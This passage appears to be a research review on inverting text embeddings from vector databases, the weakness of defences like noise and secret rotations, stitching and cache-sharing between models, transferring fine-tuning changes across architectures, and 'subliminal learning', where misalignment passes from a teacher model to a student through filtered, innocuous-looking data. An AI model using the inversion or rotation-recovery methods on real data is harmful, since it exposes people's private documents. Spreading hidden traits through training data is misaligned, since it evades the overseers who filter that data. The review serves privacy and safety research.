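Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal correspondence became public after its collapse, and used ZSinvert to reconstruct the text. They then showed GPT-4o each original email with its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. The answer was yes for up to 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of models, and for up to 67% of the tweets in a similar test on 50 tweets.

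The question is lenient, because revealing that an email is about expenses counts as much as revealing an amount. In one published example, a message about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement". In another, a message to John about trades became a line about transactions that "may await John G". These reconstructions reveal the subject and sometimes a name, but they are much less accurate than the nearly exact texts that vec2text recovers with access to the encoder.

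The 80% score is the best result from many pairs of models, and with 50 emails its margin of error is about 11 points either way. For comparison, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov asked GPT-4 the same question about Enron emails that ZSinvert had reconstructed with access to the encoder. GPT-4 answered yes for more than 80% of them with every encoder tested.

Jha and colleagues describe no control in which the judge compares an email with text generated from another email's embedding. Such a control would show how often two business emails overlap by chance. This matters because inversion methods can write plausible text even from meaningless input. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a language model given encrypted data or random numbers in the form of embeddings still wrote grammatical sentences, but they had no relation to the original text.

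These tests could overstate or understate the risk from a real leak. As in the earlier translation tests, the translators had an advantage because they had trained on other texts embedded by the supposedly unknown model. For a pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. On the other hand, the translators described earlier that need less compute work more reliably, and Dar notes that unsupervised alignment can extend inversion to unknown proprietary models.

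### Access control and encryption

The most direct defence is to prevent people from copying the vectors. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recommend that organisations treat leaked embeddings as leaked documents, which means giving a vector database the same access controls as the texts. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors encrypt disks and network connections, but the vectors remain readable in memory and through the query interface. Someone with a stolen password could therefore still read them, even though a stolen disk would be protected.

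Deleting a document may not remove its vector. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that some databases only mark deleted vectors as removed, so inversion can still recover text from them. When each vector was encrypted and the key later destroyed, nothing could be recovered.

Search systems normally have to decrypt vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is slow. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) used it to rank 128 candidate documents for an encrypted query. This took 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on one workstation and returned about 30 megabytes of data, with almost no error in the scores. The query and the scores were encrypted, but the stored documents were not.

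Even if the server can't read any vectors, it may see which records each query returns. Records that often appear together are probably about similar things. In *More Than You Expect!* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues used only this pattern and the labels of 1% of the records to infer the categories of the rest. Accuracy ranged from 27.8% to 84.3% across four datasets. Some encryption schemes also hide which records a query returns, but they require more computation and communication.

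### Adding noise

Morris and colleagues proposed adding random noise to every entry of an embedding. As *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts, they argued that a small amount would stop inversion without doing much harm to search. But ZSinvert still works with noise of 0.01 per entry. Chen, Xu and Bjerva measured what larger amounts do to both the attack and the usefulness of the embeddings. These are their results for OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, where the useful task was to classify the relation between two sentences into one of three types:

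| Noise per entry | ROUGE-L of reconstructions | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 35.6 | 67.0% |
| 0.05 | 20.6 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 44.0% |
| 1 | 11.9 | 30.5% |

Text reconstructed from random vectors has a ROUGE-L of 12.4 on this dataset. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 entries and a length of 1, so noise of 0.05 per entry has a length of about 2, about twice that of the embedding. Noise strong enough to hide the text also hides most of the information the classifier uses.

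Differential privacy adds noise with a formal guarantee that limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. The parameter ε sets that limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Kurilenko found that search was almost useless at ε = 1. The noise left search quality intact only at ε = 32,768, where someone with the original embeddings could match at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to their originals.

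Chen, Xu and Bjerva also tested two methods based on a weaker form of differential privacy, which seem to have stopped this particular attack. The remaining ROUGE-L scores were between about 11 and 13, the same as for random vectors, while classification accuracy was almost unchanged at ε = 12. The researchers concluded that the methods fail because more than 25% of the original ROUGE-L remains, but random vectors score just as high. The methods need further tests, because a stronger attack might still succeed and good classification does not guarantee good search.

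### Why a secret rotation is not enough

Another popular defence multiplies every embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix S before storing it. Search still works if the queries are multiplied by S too, because dot products don't change.

The same property makes the defence weak. Suppose an orthogonal map Q translates the original embeddings into a known model's space. Then QSᵀ translates the rotated ones, because QSᵀSu_i = Qu_i. QSᵀ is also orthogonal, so the problem is no harder for a method that searches all rotations and reflections. The rotation does not change the clusters and pairwise similarities that Dar's method and GeoWarP use to match collections. If the encoder is publicly known, the task is easier than translating between models, because an attacker can use the encoder to embed other texts of the same kind and get a cloud of points with nearly the same shape.

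Experiments with known pairs confirm that the rotation can be recovered. Kurilenko rotated 192-dimensional embeddings, estimated the rotation with the Procrustes formula, and then searched for the right document among 10,000:

| Known pairs | Average cosine after alignment | Right document first | Right document in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
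| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Fifty pairs were enough to identify most documents, long before the rotation was known exactly. Rotation also fails to protect the text if the server stores the key. In *Ghost Vectors*, rotation reduced the ROUGE-L of inverted text from 0.207 to 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reversing the rotation with a key taken from the server's settings raised the score to 0.215.

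Some systems apply a different secret transformation to the embeddings of each group of documents, so that users can search only the groups they have permission to see. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published schemes, including ones with added noise. All of them kept the groups apart in searches. But with 200 to 400 known pairs of original and transformed embeddings from a group, an attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. Even without any pairs, ordinary clustering revealed almost perfectly which documents belonged to the same group, because the original embeddings all point in roughly the same direction and each transformation turns them in a different one.

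*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives another example that needs no pairs. A rotation preserves the lengths of vectors, and the token embeddings inside a language model have such distinctive lengths that length alone is enough to identify nearly every token. Fine-tuning the embedding table removes this weakness, and text embeddings that all have length 1 don't have it.

None of these experiments ran an unpaired translator on deliberately rotated text embeddings, and Kurilenko lists such attacks as untested. Translation between models provides nearly as direct evidence, because GeoWarP also had to find an unknown rotation there, between two spaces that did not match exactly. An attacker would again be hindered mainly by having too few vectors or guessing their subject matter poorly, so a small or unusual collection may be hard to translate whether or not its owner rotates it.

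A stronger defence has to change the geometry itself or divide it into parts. Kurilenko's SHARD splits a collection into cells, each with its own secret rotation. With 256 cells, an attacker needed 8,192 known pairs spread over the collection to identify 90% of the documents, compared with 32 pairs for a single cell. However, SHARD leaves some coordinates unrotated to keep search fast, and anyone who has a copy of the same texts can still use these coordinates to identify documents.

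*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes a scheme that preserves the order of distances from a query to the documents, but not the order of distances between documents. This targets the information that unpaired translation needs. The proof shows that the order of distances between documents can change, but it doesn't show that broad clusters disappear, and Dar's method and GeoWarP start from those clusters.

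## Moving capabilities and traits between model lineages

A leaked embedding exposes one text. A map between two models might also carry something that outlasts any single input, such as a skill or a preference. Four things that it could carry are easy to confuse:

- **The content of one input.** A translated vector gives the receiver information about one text or image and nothing about the next.
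- **The use of another model's computation.** In a stitched network, the receiver finishes work that the sender began, for as long as both are running.
- **A direction that stands for a concept.** Adding a steering vector to a model's hidden vectors pushes its output towards a topic or tone, and Chen and colleagues' affine maps can convert such vectors for use in another model.
- **A lasting disposition.** This is a skill or tendency stored in the model's own weights, such as the ability to read traffic signs or a preference for owls.

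To test whether a receiver has inherited a trait as a disposition, researchers can disconnect the sender and the map and check whether the receiver still shows the trait. The right comparison is a receiver that went through the same procedure with a sender that lacks the trait, because almost any training changes a model's behaviour a little.

An ordinary stitch fails this test by construction. Training changes only T, so when someone removes T and the sender, the receiver computes exactly what it did before. The same is true of the learned links between language-model agents that *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. There the receiver's answer y to a query q follows

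y ~ p(· | q, z), with z = F(h_s(q))

where h_s(q) stands for the sender's internal vectors and F is the link. Both agents stay frozen and only F is trained. Without z, the receiver goes back to its old distribution p(· | q). A steering vector also stops working once nobody adds it, unless someone stores it permanently in the receiver as a bias.

The receiving model can retain something after the stitched models are disconnected if training also changes its weights, as Pan and colleagues' joint training did. A trait that disappears on disconnection can still matter, because if a company keeps the two models connected, the combined system behaves the same way whichever weights are responsible.

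### Stitching models from separate hospitals

Hospitals often can't share patient records, but they can share trained models. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (December 2025), Guijt, Thierens and colleagues tested whether stitching could combine such models. In one task, networks had to outline the lowest part of the bowel in MRI scans, using one dataset of 185 scans from a hospital in Leiden and another of 68 from a hospital in Amsterdam. In the other task, they had to outline polyps in frames from endoscopy videos, using datasets of 1,000 and 612 frames. For each dataset, the researchers set aside about a sixth for testing and trained five networks on different parts of the rest.

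An ordinary ensemble runs both networks and combines their final predictions. Guijt and colleagues also combined them at one matched pair of inner layers. If h_A and h_B are the two networks' representations there, the networks continue from

h′_A = ½(h_A + T_BA(h_B)) and h′_B = ½(h_B + T_AB(h_A))

where T_BA is a stitch from B to A and T_AB a stitch from A to B. Both are 1×1 convolutions or linear layers. The researchers trained them without labels, to reproduce the receiving network's own representations at the cut and further on.

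They scored the outlines mainly by the Dice score,

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels correctly marked, FP those wrongly marked and FN those missed. If a network marks 100 pixels and 80 of them belong to a polyp of 120 pixels, its score is 160/220, or 0.73.

Each network did worse on the other party's images. On test frames from the larger endoscopy dataset, the network trained on the smaller dataset scored about 0.15 lower than the one trained on the larger. On test frames from the smaller dataset, the network trained on the larger scored only 0.03 lower. An ordinary ensemble therefore helped the party with less data and hurt the party with more. Adding a well-placed pair of stitches recovered much of that loss, and some of the stitched ensembles came close to a network trained on both datasets together. A badly placed pair made the ensemble worse. Across all the datasets,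 the best position was about 61% of the way through the network, and the last position was consistently the worst. Stitches near the start had little effect.

The benefit was mostly robustness to unfamiliar images. On a party's own test images, the methods usually differed little, even where the differences were statistically significant. The networks also shared a task and came from the same automatic design program, which makes stitching easier.

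Stitching does not improve either hospital's individual network. The combined system has to run both, and it takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble. Guijt and colleagues suggest training a compact network to imitate the stitched one. That network could pass the inheritance test, but it would acquire the skill from training done after the stitching.

### Exchanging caches instead of text

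Language-model agents usually cooperate by writing to each other. This is slow because the sender generates its message one token at a time, and a short message leaves out most of what the sender computed. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) instead connects the models through their key–value caches, which store the attention vectors for each token so that the model doesn't have to process earlier text again.

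Both models first process the same question. A small trained network, the fuser, then changes the receiver's cache at layer n from C_n to

C′_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m)

where S_m is the sender's cache at the matching layer. A learned gate decides at which layers to make the change. Fu and colleagues froze both models and trained the fuser on 500,000 general instruction examples, using the receiver's next-token loss.

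For comparison, they had the sender write an analysis of the question for the receiver to use. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 37.0% on four multiple-choice tests by itself. These are the averages over the same tests, with the time per question:

| Sender | Sender alone | With text | With caches | Time, text | Time, caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
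| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
| Qwen3-4B, base version | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

The base version of Qwen3-4B scored so low by itself because it often ignored the instructions. Its cache was still useful to the receiver.

Exchanging caches beat exchanging text by 3 to 5 points and was faster. But a control experiment suggests that little of the gain came from the other model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, the average was 46.4%. About 9.5 of the 11 points gained with Qwen2.5-0.5B therefore also appeared with a sender that contained no knowledge the receiver lacked. Fine-tuning the receiver on the same data without a sender gave 41.5%. The comparison with text is also uneven because the fuser had 500,000 training examples, while the models that exchanged text had no extra training.

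Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the receiver's cache with the converted one, which is closer to ordinary stitching. Average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In this design, the sender's cache helped only when added to the receiver's own.

Testing a receiver that already has the question is a poor way to tell whether content crosses between models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) therefore also tested receivers without direct access to the sender's input. The aligned caches carried usable information in an experiment where three agents shared separate documents and in a transfer from Mistral to Qwen. When both agents had the same input, caches outperformed text on familiar kinds of task for six pairs of Qwen3 models.

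In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the receiver used the sender's computation only through the fuser, and its own weights never changed. Without the fuser, its score would return to 37.0%.

### Moving a fine-tuning change to another base model

A map can also convert a change to a model's weights, and then the result is permanent. The difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning is its task vector,

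τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Adding τ to a base model from another lineage normally achieves nothing, because the two models use different coordinates. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, solved this with two rotations per layer. They ran the same inputs through both base models, A and B, and recorded the vectors that entered and left each layer. The Procrustes formula then gave a map Q_in from A's incoming vectors to B's, and a map Q_out from A's outgoing vectors to B's. The change for B's layer is

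τ_B = Q_out τ_A Q_inᵀ

The product Q_out τ_A Q_inᵀ is applied from right to left: Q_inᵀ expresses B's incoming vector in A's coordinates, τ_A computes the change that fine-tuning made in A, and Q_out converts this change to B's coordinates. For example, if B's space is A's rotated by 90 degrees, a change along A's first axis becomes a change along B's second. When the models differ in width, the maps fit the smaller space inside the larger one.

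Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on image encoders from the CLIP family, separately trained on different data in the first two rows below and on the same data in the third. The accuracies are averages over eight classification tasks:

| Change in the receiving model | Before | With the transported change | Fine-tuned directly | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
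| Same design | 60.3% | 75.5% | 92.3% | 47% |
| Wider and deeper | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |

For the models of the same design, adding the original task vector without a map gave only 60.6%. For the wider model, sending a random change through fitted maps gave about 59%. The improvement therefore depended on both the alignment and what A had learned.

The transfer worked better on some tasks than others. In the wider model, accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 39.2% to 64.3%, and accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 57.1% to 77.2%. Accuracy on traffic signs rose only from 49.6% to 59.5%, compared with 98.6% after direct fine-tuning.

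The method also worked between two sizes of T5, a language model. Rinaldi and colleagues froze the smaller model and trained a linear classifier on its vectors for five tasks that involve judging how two sentences are related. With 20 batches of training examples, the transported change raised the average from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the improvement shrank to 4 points because the classifier did well without the change.

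In May 2026, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, reported consistently better results by changing how they fit the output map. For a linear layer trained by plain gradient descent, the task vector is a sum over training steps,

τ = −Σ_t η_t g_tᵀ x_t

where x_t is the row vector that enters the layer, g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η_t is the learning rate. Son and colleagues therefore aligned the two models' gradients on the output side, where Rinaldi and colleagues had aligned outgoing vectors. They also measured the mismatch that makes a map necessary. Two image models of the same width had a high CKA, yet the cosine between their vectors for the same input was close to zero until a rotation aligned them.

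These transfers pass the inheritance test because, once τ_B has been added to B's weights, B keeps the skill without A or the maps. The method requires access to the internals of both base models and a set of shared inputs, which in the image experiments came from the task's own training data. The transfers moved skills at classifying or summarising, and neither group of researchers reports moving a trait such as a preference or a habit of refusal.

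### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Traits of that kind can pass between models of the same lineage without any map. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
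2. Give it short lists of numbers to continue, and discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model and never receives the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "owl". The teacher plays no part in the last step, so the student has inherited the preference. More serious traits can spread in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that benign data from a misaligned teacher, even after strict filtering, made an aligned student from the same starting model less aligned.

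The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA fine-tuning restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product BA of low rank. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student with a rank-1 change named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely.

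*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile product of LoRA settings, strongest at intermediate ranks and absent with full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the intermediate peak disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Penalizing large weight changes restored transfer at high ranks, and full fine-tuning also produced it with far more data. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a trait can't pass between two models.

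Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. For small changes, the argument is short. Let both start at θ₀ and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ. For an unrelated input x, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. One small gradient step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

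δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

and the dot product of the two changes is

δ·Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

So on any input, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it towards that change. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different too, and the two changes need not be related. The argument covers one small step and does not establish whether that step is large enough to change behaviour.

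The effect also appears in a toy version with image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network with ten outputs for image classes and some extra "ghost" outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify images. The student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, yet it gains some of the teacher's ability to classify images.

### Why similar geometry was not enough

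Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's traits did not transfer to a student through numbers when the two models came from different base models. This is puzzling if separately trained language models arrange concepts in similar ways, since both should have some direction that represents owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They computed the average change in the teacher's residual stream when it was instructed to love an animal. An uninstructed model with this vector added generated numbers that passed the preference to students, while an instructed teacher with the vector removed generated numbers that passed on almost none of it. The students had learned a closely aligned vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the preference. When an animal's vector did not steer the model's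 answers, the preference for that animal did not pass to a student either.

Steering any model towards owls makes it more likely to write about owls. It also shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways that depend on the details of that model's weights. Filtering removes the first effect entirely, so the student trains only on the second.

Suppose the owl direction happens to make 087 more likely in the teacher. It does the same in a student from the same base model, so training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student along the owl direction. In a model from another lineage, the owl direction might make 412 more likely instead, and training on 087 would push that model in a different direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both models need the same internal links between a bias and the resulting shift in output.

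Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model with its own vector generally helped it predict numbers it had written under the same instruction. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

A rotation might still convert one model's owl direction into the other's, but the student receives only numbers, and nothing in its training supplies that rotation. Stitching and translation rely on the geometric relationships between inputs with different meanings, and these need not include a direction's side effects on number tokens.

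### Exceptions across lineages

Some later experiments did pass preferences between lineages. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose, and filters remove answers that refer to the subject of its preference. According to Feng and colleagues, this worked between different models, but people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered text. The student may therefore have learned from meaning that the filters missed and that any model could use.

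Number sequences provide a harder test. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran it on many pairs of small Pythia and OLMo models. They measured the probability that a student gave to the target animal, then counted how many students scored above every control student trained on neutral numbers. The last column gives the median increase among those students only:

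| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
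| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is far above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary. They helped in Pythia, but in OLMo sharing the training data helped slightly more. Transfer between different models was usually weak, though a few students were exceptions. In one Pythia run with different starting weights and data order, the probability rose by 61 points.

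Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. Within a single Pythia model, the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. The experiment didn't test whether frequencies also explain transfer between different models.

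In a second set of experiments, the student model generated ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing the animal names eliminated almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer in that case was an explicit preference for the animal's name, which a student can learn without sharing any internal structure with the teacher.

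Most of the detailed results come from a model with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting text. The effect may be stronger or weaker in large chat models.

### How porous the boundaries are

Models within a lineage often need no map between them. Fu and colleagues mention DroidSpeak, a system that reuses caches between models fine-tuned from the same base. Sharma and Trivedi (November 2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned language models can generally still process the internal vectors of the models they came from. For models from different lineages, the question is how much a shared geometry can make up for the lack of a common origin.

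One interpretation is that shared geometry allows whatever one model learns to be transferred to models in other lineages. The transported fine-tuning changes are the best evidence for this, because a rotation fitted on ordinary inputs permanently transferred a third to a half of a visual skill to another base model. They also refute the simplest form of the opposite interpretation, that maps can transfer content but can't produce lasting changes in the receiving model.

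Similar geometry made transfer possible in those experiments, but someone with access to both models still had to fit a map for every layer and write the result into the second model's weights. When the models were connected only by training data with no visible trace of the trait, strong transfer was common within a lineage and rare outside it. A developer who trains on another company's model outputs therefore has more reason to worry about traits that show in the text than about hidden ones, unless the two models share a base.

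There is less evidence on whether a deliberate transfer could carry a preference as well as a skill. Researchers could test this with a harmless preference by fine-tuning one model to favour owls, transferring the change to a model from another lineage with Rinaldi and colleagues' method, and asking the second model for its favourite animal. As a control, they could transfer a change from neutral fine-tuning. Skills such as reading house numbers are tied to particular inputs, which the fitting data can include, but a preference may appear in any conversation, so the maps might have to be accurate over a much wider range of text.
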